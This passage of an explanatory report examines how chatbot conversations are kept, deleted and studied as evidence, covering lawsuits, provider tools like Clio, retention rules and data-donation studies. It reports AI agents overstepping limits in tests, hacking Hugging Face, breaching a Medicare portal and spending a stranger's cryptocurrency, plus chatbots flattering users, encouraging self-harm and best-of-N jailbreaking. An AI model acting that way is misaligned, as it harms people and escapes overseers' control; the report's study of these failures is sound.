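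Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the American statute applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had also failed to show that it was unable to consent to disclosure itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The Act lets a party to a communication agree to its release, and OpenAI is arguably the recipient of a message typed to ChatGPT. This part of the ruling is narrow because Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to make its case, so another provider could still make a better one.

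Corley also considered a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the exchanges. She allowed the redaction of operational guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. The plaintiffs had also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

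Her order required the plaintiffs to file their complaints and briefs publicly on 8 December. Reports differ on how much of the chat logs stays closed. Bot Mutiny describes the complete logs as a separate exhibit that stays closed while the parties negotiate over sealing it. The Canadian Press reports that only the conversations about weapons and explosives stay closed for now.

This ruling also concerned secrecy, since both sides already had the chats and the question was whether anyone else could read the parts in the filings. Of the plaintiffs so far, only the news publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying records. A longer retention period would not have helped Adams's estate or the newspapers that wanted the Tumbler Ridge chats, because those records already existed. The estate and the newspapers needed someone with the authority to open them.

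OpenAI's motion to dismiss the suits is in tension with its case for confidentiality. Altman's proposed "AI privilege" would give ChatGPT the confidentiality of a psychotherapist. That confidentiality comes with professional duties, including a duty in some circumstances to break it and warn others when a patient threatens an identifiable person. In the motion, OpenAI denies having that duty.

### 1,800 refusals

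OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits became public with most of its redactions removed on 7 December, several weeks after the company filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI had been asking the court to dismiss the suits since September, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). In the motion, the company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, as it had accused the Raines. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

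If those figures are right, they undercut a claim by the families who sued in April that ChatGPT did not challenge her or direct her to real-world help. Someone who had read only the passages in their complaints, or the leaked exchanges in the magazine Mother Jones, could easily have believed that claim. Mother Jones reported, partly from unnamed sources, that the chatbot had encouraged her interest in weapons and advised her on getting around its safeguards.

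But OpenAI's figures are also a selection. A count of refusals means little without the number of dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered. The safeguards nearly always worked if she made 1,850 dangerous requests in total, but they failed most of the time if she made 5,000. The total also depends on what OpenAI counts as a refusal, and on whether she got an answer by rephrasing the question a minute later. Only someone with the full logs can settle these questions, and so far the only people who have them are parties to the case or police.

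The parties also disagree about whether updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI says they made it harder. According to the company, she complained about the newer version after a run of cautious answers, wrote that she would switch to another AI, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. A reader would need the date and model version of each reply, as well as its text, to test either claim. If she did switch, another company may hold part of the evidence.

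When either side can quote chats selectively, the obvious remedy is to give an independent reader the complete record. Courts have dealt with this problem before, when they made OpenAI give the news publishers its whole sample of chats rather than a selection. The record does not have to be published, and in a case like Tumbler Ridge publishing all of it would be reckless.

Even if complete logs show that ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer, they cannot establish that the attack would not have happened without that answer. "What causes somebody to commit an atrocity is often not clear," the law professor Eric Goldman told Brumfiel.

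### Consent after death

Soelberg, Van Rootselaar and Adam Raine are dead and cannot consent to anyone reading their chats. This is a serious objection to keeping chats as evidence, and Corley's ruling does not fully resolve it. She noted that no individual had asserted a privacy interest, but the person with the most obvious interest was dead and could not assert it. Adam Raine had told a chatbot things he had not told his parents, and some of them became public through the suit. Conversations like these also contain other people's secrets, which is a good reason for the redactions Corley allowed.

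Ars Technica found in December 2025 that OpenAI had no policy on what happens to a user's data after death. Ordinary chats have no expiry date, so a dead user's chats may last for years with nobody entitled to open them. Access can depend on luck, since parents who can unlock a phone may be able to read everything, while a family without the password has to ask OpenAI.

Other companies let users decide in advance some of what happens to their data when they die. Google will share a dead user's Gmail if the user arranged this beforehand, though its help pages do not list Gemini's memory among the data it can share, according to the blog veda.ng. Facebook lets users name a "legacy contact" who can look after a memorial page but cannot read private messages. The blog points out that this approach works poorly for ChatGPT, where private conversation is the whole product.

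OpenAI could offer a similar choice, which would settle many ordinary cases but not the hardest ones. Few teenagers will make arrangements for after their deaths, and a person preparing an attack has no reason to leave the evidence to investigators. The victims have a claim to the truth whether or not the attacker consents. Courts already weigh such claims against privacy when they admit a dead person's letters or medical files, and they should do the same with chats. Consent is less of an obstacle when the user survives. Two of the plaintiffs whom Tech Justice Law represents, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are recovering and can decide for themselves what to disclose.

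### Who ends up in court

Lawsuits are a bad sample of what chatbots do. Before the September filings, Bond counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms, most of them involving ChatGPT. ChatGPT is so widely used that a few dozen suits can't show how often it fails. Lawyers also look for cases. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page from the law firm that represents many of the families, invites relatives of victims to get in touch. A firm that recruits clients this way will tend to find deaths, and will choose those with the most damaging transcripts.

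Deletion also causes some cases to go uncounted, because a family that finds no chats has little reason to suspect a chatbot and little evidence to put in a complaint. Less dramatic failures, such as the wrong answer about a painkiller, rarely reach a lawyer. Court cases can establish what a model said to one person, sometimes in great detail. But measuring how often it says such things requires a sample of ordinary conversations, and the providers hold nearly all of those.

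## The providers' case: study chats inside the company and publish totals

The companies that run chatbots propose their own solution to the shortage of evidence. They can use software to search millions of conversations before they are deleted, then publish how often something happens without showing anyone's text.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, argues that companies need this knowledge because testers can check a model only for problems they have already thought of. But users confide in Claude, and reading their chats is repetitive and sometimes distressing work. Millions of messages also arrive each day, far more than any team could read. Even the hundreds of contractors in OpenAI's Project Lily can cover only a small fraction of ChatGPT's traffic. Anthropic therefore had a language model read the chats.

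This approach is compatible with deletion, since a company can count the failures in a month's chats, then erase the chats and keep the count. But once the chats are erased, nobody can use them to answer a question the company didn't ask at the time.

### How Clio works

Clio, Anthropic's tool for this, starts by extracting features from each conversation. Software computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns, and a language model writes the others, such as a short description of what the user wanted. For the man on the blood thinner, the description might be "asks whether two medicines are safe together".

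Clio then groups similar descriptions. It converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a set number of groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats until the groups stop changing. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it. There can be thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them under broader headings for analysts to browse.

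Privacy checks run alongside these steps. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out private details when it summarises a chat, and again when it describes a group. Clio discards any group that contains too few chats or too few separate accounts, so one person with 500 similar chats does not make a group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum group size. A model then reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues count details that would point to a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private.

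Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics it already knew. Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, it produced no groups with private information. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own tests, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that free-text summaries make it hard to guarantee privacy mathematically. Cost is no obstacle, since a run on 100,000 chats cost $48.81.

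The first published results came from a million chats on Claude's free and Pro plans. Anthropic left out its business customers, so the claim that a provider can study every conversation was too strong. Most of the findings concerned what people use Claude for. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10% of chats. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Anthropic used it to find places where its safety filters flagged too much or too little, too.

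### What the companies have found

Anthropic has since used Clio to look for harm to users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might weaken people's judgment. They looked for chats that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user let Claude make a moral judgment or a personal decision. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 chats. About 1 in 300 chats involved a severely vulnerable user.

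The group summaries describe Claude endorsing elaborate persecution stories with words like "CONFIRMED" and writing romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Some of those users later regretted sending them. Chats with moderate or severe problems got more thumbs-up ratings than average, which is the best evidence for the providers' case. People do not complain about answers they like, so a researcher who relied on complaints or donated chats would probably miss many of these chats.

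Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to studying one transcript at a time, so they could not follow a user whose beliefs grew stranger over months of separate chats. This limitation matters for cases like Adam Raine's. They found that problems became more common in chats with user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the models or the people sending feedback had changed.

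OpenAI published its own estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week* (2025), so even a very small percentage of users is a large number of people.

| Possible sign in the chats | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
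|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI also warned that the estimates could change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when the thing measured is so rare.

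These figures count users in distress, not model failures. OpenAI said an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it gave no rate for ordinary traffic before or after. A 65% cut could take the rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI did give absolute scores for test conversations about suicide and self-harm, where 91% of the new model's answers met the company's standard, up from 77%. It chose those conversations because they were hard, so the 9% failure rate is a poor guide to everyday use. Even the clinicians who helped judge answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

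A newer OpenAI study, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), comes closer to a search for unknown failures. It used AI models to find old ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to work out whether the chatbot had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behavior in these chats as in others. In one, it insisted that there had been no recent earthquake near a user who had just felt one. In another, a user gave an ambiguous instruction for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT's code deleted all their data.

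This method would probably miss the painkiller answer, because the man was satisfied with it. Sheahan's study is also limited to users whose settings let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and it gives examples of failures but not their frequency. Newer models were better at spotting failures than older ones, so even for its own purposes a provider has a reason not to delete chats early. A model released next year might find errors in this year's chats that today's models overlook.

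### A failure too rare to publish

Published totals can omit a failure even when the company is trying to find it. Suppose Anthropic samples a million chats, and in 1 of every 10,000 Claude wrongly says that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. The sample contains 100 such chats. If the company publishes only groups of 1,000 or more, readers won't learn of the failure unless the company samples at least ten million chats. Yet if users had 100 million chats a day, Claude would give that answer 10,000 times a day.

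A lower minimum of 50 would help only if Clio put the 100 chats in one group. If it sorted them by medicine into five groups of 20, it would discard all five. More likely, it would put them in a group of perhaps 20,000 questions about medicines, nearly all of which Claude had answered correctly. The summary would describe what people had asked and leave out the errors.

Analysts can avoid this by having the model label wrong answers instead of topics, but then false alarms become a problem. If the model catches 90 of the 100 bad answers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 999,900 chats, it flags about 1,090 in all, of which about 1,000 are harmless. That group is large enough to publish, but it is nearly eleven times the true number of bad answers. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its figures on distress and compares it to screening for a rare disease. To correct the number, someone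 has to check at least a sample of the flagged chats, so the company must keep the text until then.

A provider could easily solve part of the problem by publishing rates for small groups and withholding only the descriptions, since a bare rate such as "about 1 in 10,000" identifies nobody. Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues describe it, does not allow this because it drops small groups before an analyst sees them.

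### Thirty days for the strongest models

Providers can study only the chats they keep. In June 2026 Anthropic decided it was keeping too little data from its strongest models, so it set a 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models that covers even customers with zero data retention agreements. Nothing changed for consumers because Anthropic already stored their chats.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* justifies keeping chats on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. Spies and extortionists can also spread an operation over many requests. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record of it will miss the pattern.

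Anthropic staff may open a stored conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations, using software that blocks copying and downloading. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

Customers objected anyway. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5, the public Mythos-class model, while its lawyers studied the rule, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains that Microsoft was worried about confidential information and customer data, some of which a rival company might see during an investigation. Forrester's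 *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that customers could not opt out. In lebovic's discussion thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter singled out Anthropic's promise to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases" and noted that for a coding agent, "all traffic" is practically a company's entire codebase.

Anthropic responded in September by announcing that business customers could store the records themselves. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software still scans the records for patterns, but it sends its warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. In late November, the default was still to keep records for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, although eligible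 customers could temporarily return to zero data retention for their internal work. By then, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring its strongest models without keeping customers' text, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic's original argument is useful to anyone who wants chats kept, because the company has a commercial reason to promise instant deletion. But the rule mainly targets people who misuse the models and agents that do damage on their own, not ordinary wrong answers. Under the September arrangement, a bank whose AI agent misbehaves may be the only party with the full record, and it has little reason to publish that record if it is embarrassing.

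### Nineteen disclosed cases

The main objection to internal research is that the company chooses what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues partly concede this, listing competition among the reasons providers withhold data on how people use their models, even when releasing it would serve the public.

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how that choice works in practice. The evidence comes from AI agents in the company's own tests and training runs, so OpenAI held the logs and no user's privacy was at stake. In July some of these agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI did not look at the right logs in time. Its staff realised that the models had broken out only when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, one of the company's security engineers said in a talk reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

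OpenAI did know of another case, in which its agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits since mid-May to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said nothing publicly until outside researchers and Reuters exposed the case, and then explained that it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Outsiders found other traces on the open web. Fortune (2026) reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times.

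OpenAI then drew up rules for disclosing such incidents and published its first six reports under them in September. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one of the latest four, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

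The disclosures are valuable because outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of learning about the wallet or the model's reasoning. But outsiders cannot tell from them how many cases OpenAI found and left out. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that US transparency laws would not have covered these events.

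The best-documented delay is OpenAI's in reporting its breach of a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, because the government tabled its correspondence in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on 19 June. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reporting security problems, and the agency's staff noticed the message the next day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, but the prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

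Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident. For the remaining 29 or more, it knew and did not tell the agency. A more diligent search would have shortened the first period, but shortening the second would have required a duty to report or a company more willing to do so. Finding the incident also depended on old logs. If OpenAI had erased its test runs after 30 days, as it does with deleted chats, the June logs would have been gone by 19 July, and a review that reached them later would have found nothing.

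### Letting outsiders check

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The first visit lasted two days, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

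OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigators could examine, excluded its own investigation process from their review, and could redact anything that was not already public. METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its text noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also disclosed that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

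The visit was still a real check, because the investigators could read raw records and publish conclusions that OpenAI had not written. METR had looked inside these companies before. According to 80,000 Hours, METR catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions in May 2026. Anthropic, which reported three break-ins by its own models in July, said it planned to have METR review those too.

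Nobody appears to have published a comparable check of a provider's research on user chats. Anthropic's study on users' judgment had four authors, two of whom worked outside the company, and more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its work on distress. These outsiders contributed expertise as co-authors and advisers, but they did not serve as auditors. Outsiders can test Clio on public collections of chats because Anthropic published its method, but they cannot rerun it on the conversations behind Anthropic's numbers.

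An audit would not require publishing any chats. A few approved people could work on the company's premises, as METR's did, where they would draw their own sample of chats and choose which failures to count. They would have to do this before the chats were deleted, or the provider would have to save a sample for them. For OpenAI's October 2025 figures, they could start by measuring how often ChatGPT gave a bad answer to someone in distress, which OpenAI left out.

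## The case for leaving the record to the user

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts only because the company invited it to, but a user who still has a chat can show it to a researcher without asking anyone. Another view of deletion, which builds on this difference, is that a conversation belongs to the person who had it, and that this person should decide whether to keep, export, erase or donate it, whatever the provider prefers.

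Leaving the record to the user is attractive because each user can choose between privacy and evidence, instead of one choice being made for everyone. Users can delete a chat if they regret asking about a symptom, or keep it if the answer harmed them. Researchers read only what users have agreed to give them, a practice known as data donation. However, this approach works badly for users who have died or who never noticed a failure.

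The claim that a chat record belongs to the user is more moral than legal. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, but it does not give them ownership of that data. To give users real control, a provider would have to offer a complete export and stop deleting chats that users have not chosen to delete.

### Two histories that users lost

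Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, used ChatGPT for two years to help with grant applications, publications and teaching. In August 2025 he switched off the setting that let OpenAI use his data, to see whether all the functions would still work. His chats disappeared and his project folders emptied. "No warning appeared. There was no undo option," he wrote in a column for Nature, quoted in PC Gamer's *A professor lost two years of 'carefully structured academic work' in ChatGPT*. He had copies of some of the material, but OpenAI's support service eventually told him the rest was permanently lost.

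OpenAI disputed that there had been no warning. It said that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a user permanently deletes a chat, and it advised professional users to make their own backups, according to unwire.hk (2026). That does not fully answer Bucher's complaint, because he says he changed a data setting and did not ask to delete anything, and no one could verify what he pressed without OpenAI's own logs.

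The preservation order in the New York Times case was still in force that month, so OpenAI may have been holding his chats for the court when he could no longer open them.

In April 2026, Chai, an app for chatting and role-playing with invented characters, began hiding every message more than 14 days old. Its founder, Will Beauchamp, called the change an experiment. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users got no notice. Some said they were cancelling subscriptions that cost about $30 a month, and one had lost a story built up over a year. Another asked Chai to "at least let us know beforehand so we can save our chats".

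Within a week Beauchamp promised to bring longer histories back, saying his team had reviewed its cloud storage costs and found a way. PiunikaWeb had already guessed that Chai shortened them to save money. Chai's users succeeded because there were many of them and some were paying customers. One person who needed a single old chat as evidence would have had much less influence.

There is no sign that either company was trying to hide a model failure. Users lost their records through a setting and a product experiment, and the only copies safe from such changes were the ones they had already downloaded.

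### From the user's account to the researcher

ChatGPT has an official feature for exporting chats. The user opens Settings, chooses Data Controls and then Export Data, and OpenAI emails a link to a folder with the chats in a file called conversations.json. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental impact of chatbots, gives these steps. Its participants ran a short program on their own file and reported only how many queries they had made, so the researchers never saw their conversations.

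Most studies need the text of the conversations. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT data under Article 15 of the GDPR and donate it. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered $5 for the conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files. The export includes the time of each message, the model used, any ratings the user gave and a list of shared links. Half of the donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR does not ordinarily apply, so they relied on OpenAI offering them the same export it offers Europeans.

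In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full ChatGPT histories, the largest such collection among these studies. Before each upload, a program on the user's computer removed names, email addresses and similar details.

Character.AI, where users create and share chatbots with invented personalities, required a different method. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a Chrome extension that saved a user's conversations to a file. Donors could read the file and black out passages before submitting it. Without donors, outsiders can see how people set up these chatbots but not how the bots behave. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI bots from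 public pages, but they point out that a description shows only what its creator wanted the bot to do.

Researchers can also get chats from a company that has already recruited donors. Measure Protocol pays people who opt in to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) received conversations from 2,626 of the company's American users, with direct identifiers removed.

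A paid panel will contain few people whose lives a chatbot has upended. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found some through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support community for people emotionally harmed by AI. With its members' consent, the nonprofit removed identifying details from their logs and gave the logs to the researchers. Other participants, some of them referred by journalists, uploaded logs through a survey that the researchers advertised publicly.

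One donation can serve several studies. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected conversations from users of Character.AI and Replika, an app that gives each user a single AI companion. Two later teams reused the conversations.

| Collected by | Service | How users handed over their chats | Donors | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini | Paid panel | 2,626 | About 395,000 conversations, divided by topic |
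| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | ChatGPT | Official export, paid | 1,252 | 202,590 conversations |
| Karnam and colleagues | ChatGPT | Legal access request, paid | 300 | 138,231 conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI | Browser extension, paid | 237 | 4,664 sessions |
| Hwang and colleagues | Character.AI, Replika | Transcripts or screenshots | 167 | 553 transcripts |
| Moore and colleagues | Mostly OpenAI models | Survey upload or support group | 19 | 4,761 conversations |

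### What donated chats have shown about models

The providers have not published a failure rate for ordinary use, and the health study comes closest to supplying one. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found 15,555 conversations about health in their collection and had a Google model score ChatGPT's replies for the likelihood and severity of harm and for missing safeguards. They rated each conversation by its worst reply. About one in five was high-risk, and the share was between a third and a half for questions about symptoms or existing conditions. Common problems included giving unsafe advice about medicines and failing to send the user to a doctor.

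They then had the Google model score some of the replies again, with a profile of what the user had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were then rated high-risk. For example, if the man on the blood thinner had mentioned his medicine in March and asked only about a painkiller in May, someone reading the May chat alone might see nothing wrong with the answer. Anthropic's researchers could not have made this comparison, because they had to study one transcript at a time to protect privacy. Donors can make it possible by handing over their whole history.

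Because the export names the model, the study could also compare versions. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise remained after the study adjusted for country and question type, but people may have used later models differently in ways the adjustment missed.

Software assigned the risk scores, and nobody checked what happened to the users. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each. This suggests that false alarms were uncommon, but it could not show how many faults the software missed.

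An export can also reveal behaviour that the user never sees on the screen. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined files from 80 of the donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* and found the messages by which ChatGPT saves facts about a user to its memory. A search for words such as "remember" and "store" found no user request behind 96% of the 2,050 saved memories. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as health details unless asked, yet 35% of the participants had health information in their memories.

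In the full group of 300, Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT presented itself in human terms in 47.1% of its messages, a rate that doubled over the period. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of its suggestions about where to go next also grew, from about 11% to almost 50%. Only long histories can show such changes, and these donors had been active for 714 days on average.

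Wang and colleagues used their panel to study a milder failure, answers that people cannot follow. They searched more than 84,000 conversations about money and health for users who repeated a question or asked what a reply meant. Long answers and varied vocabulary were not always a problem. Varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated questions when answers were short, but the benefit faded as answers grew longer.

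The delusion study had far fewer donors, but the cases were far more serious. Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, or from their families. One of the users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The team drew up 28 categories of behaviour and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. In a check of 560 labels, 77.9% matched the majority judgment of human readers.

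The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 17% in one place and one-third in another, and even the lower figure is alarming. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, although this does not prove that the romance kept people talking.

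These percentages describe 19 people, whom the researchers selected partly because their logs showed signs of delusion. We cannot use these figures to estimate how common such conversations are, and without a comparison group we cannot know whether the chatbots flattered these users more than anyone else. The providers' totals are better for measuring frequency, but only the logs show the sequence of events, sometimes over tens of thousands of messages. More than 80% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so they are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

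The Character.AI survey revealed more about users than about models. Zhang and colleagues sorted the donated sessions by subject and found emotional and social support in 80.3% of them and role-play with illicit or taboo themes in 30.7%. Donors with a larger share of companionship chats reported lower well-being, but unhappy people may be more likely to seek out companions. The chatbots evidently took part in the dark role-play, but nobody graded their replies, so the study does not show how often they should have refused.

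In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified chatbot replies in the transcripts that Hwang's team had collected. When users were distressed, Replika tended to ask questions and offer warmth, while Character.AI's bots had no dominant response. In a controlled study, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, and it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. The comparison between services is loose because the donated chats and the controlled ones came from different people in different circumstances. The software that labelled the replies also missed about two-thirds of the cases in which a chatbot pushed back, set a limit or referred the user elsewhere.

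Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, searched the same collection for signs that users depended too much on their companions. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of 114 conversations, and evidence of harm to the user or their relationships in 10.5%. This too is mainly a finding about people, but the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat every attachment to a chatbot as a failure.

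### Who donates

The Character.AI survey measured how donors differ from other users. All 1,131 participants answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues then offered them $20, five times the payment for the survey, to add their chats, and only 237 (21%) did.

People who told chatbots more about themselves were more likely to donate, with about 46% higher odds for each unit on the self-disclosure scale. Single people and long-standing users were also more willing. Each unit on the survey's measure of intensity, which combined heavier use and stronger attachment, went with about 43% lower odds of donating. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, but the regression table and its caption both show lower odds. Donors also reported lower well-being.

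These differences could bias a study of model failures in either direction. Unhappy people who confide a great deal may have more conversations in which a bad answer matters, so donated chats could exaggerate the problem. But if the most intense users don't donate, the collection will lack some of the people with the most at stake. Nobody can tell from the donated chats alone which effect is larger.

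Zhang and colleagues used a two-step Heckman model to correct for selection. They first estimated how likely each of the 1,131 people was to donate their chats, using facts known about all of them. They then analysed the donors' chats with an added term for unmeasured traits that might affect both donating and well-being.

In the first step they used age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but left out self-disclosure and intensity, the two clearest differences they had found. They used the same characteristics again in the second step. Without a separate variable that affects donating but not well-being, such a correction depends heavily on assumptions about unmeasured traits. It is better than ignoring the problem, but it does not make the 237 donors representative, and it cannot correct for donors choosing which chats to share.

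More people agreed to donate in the study by Hwang's team (167 of 303). Nguyen and colleagues say that the 130 people whose transcripts they could use were demographically similar to the whole survey group. That is only partly reassuring, because the clearest differences in the Character.AI survey were in how people used the chatbot.

Recruitment narrows the range of donors further. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded occasional users. The donors to the health study were online workers, mostly young men in India and Pakistan. A browser extension also puts off people who are less comfortable with computers. However, most donors wrote their chats before they heard of the study, so they had no reason to behave differently for the researchers.

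### What a donor cannot hand over

People cannot donate chats that no longer exist, so data donation depends on long retention, even though its supporters want to leave that choice to users. Bucher could not have given his two years of conversations to a researcher, and people who used temporary chats or cleared their history out of embarrassment cannot donate those conversations either. Donors, who averaged 714 active days, could have supplied only a small part of their histories if ChatGPT had hidden everything older than 14 days, as Chai did.

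When an export is missing or too awkward to use, people take screenshots. Nguyen and colleagues dropped 37 of the 167 consenting donors, more than a fifth, because they had supplied only screenshots of fragments. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that were hard to parse, such as image files. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI companions, participants searched their histories for passages they were willing to share and posted pictures of them. Such excerpts suit research on what the relationship meant to participants, but they are poor evidence of a failure because, as in the Raine case, readers need to see what came before.

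Even a complete transcript may lack the facts needed to explain it. Moore and colleagues could not work out which model had written the replies for nine of their 19 participants. Of the 130 people whose transcripts Nguyen and colleagues kept, only 63 had transcripts with usable dates.

The person who creates a bot on Character.AI writes instructions for its personality, and the donated transcripts do not include them. If a bot answers a grieving user coldly, a reader cannot tell whether the fault lies with the company's model or with a user who designed a cold character. Zhang and colleagues also could not see when the company had changed its moderation rules during the period their chats covered, from November 2022 to January 2025.

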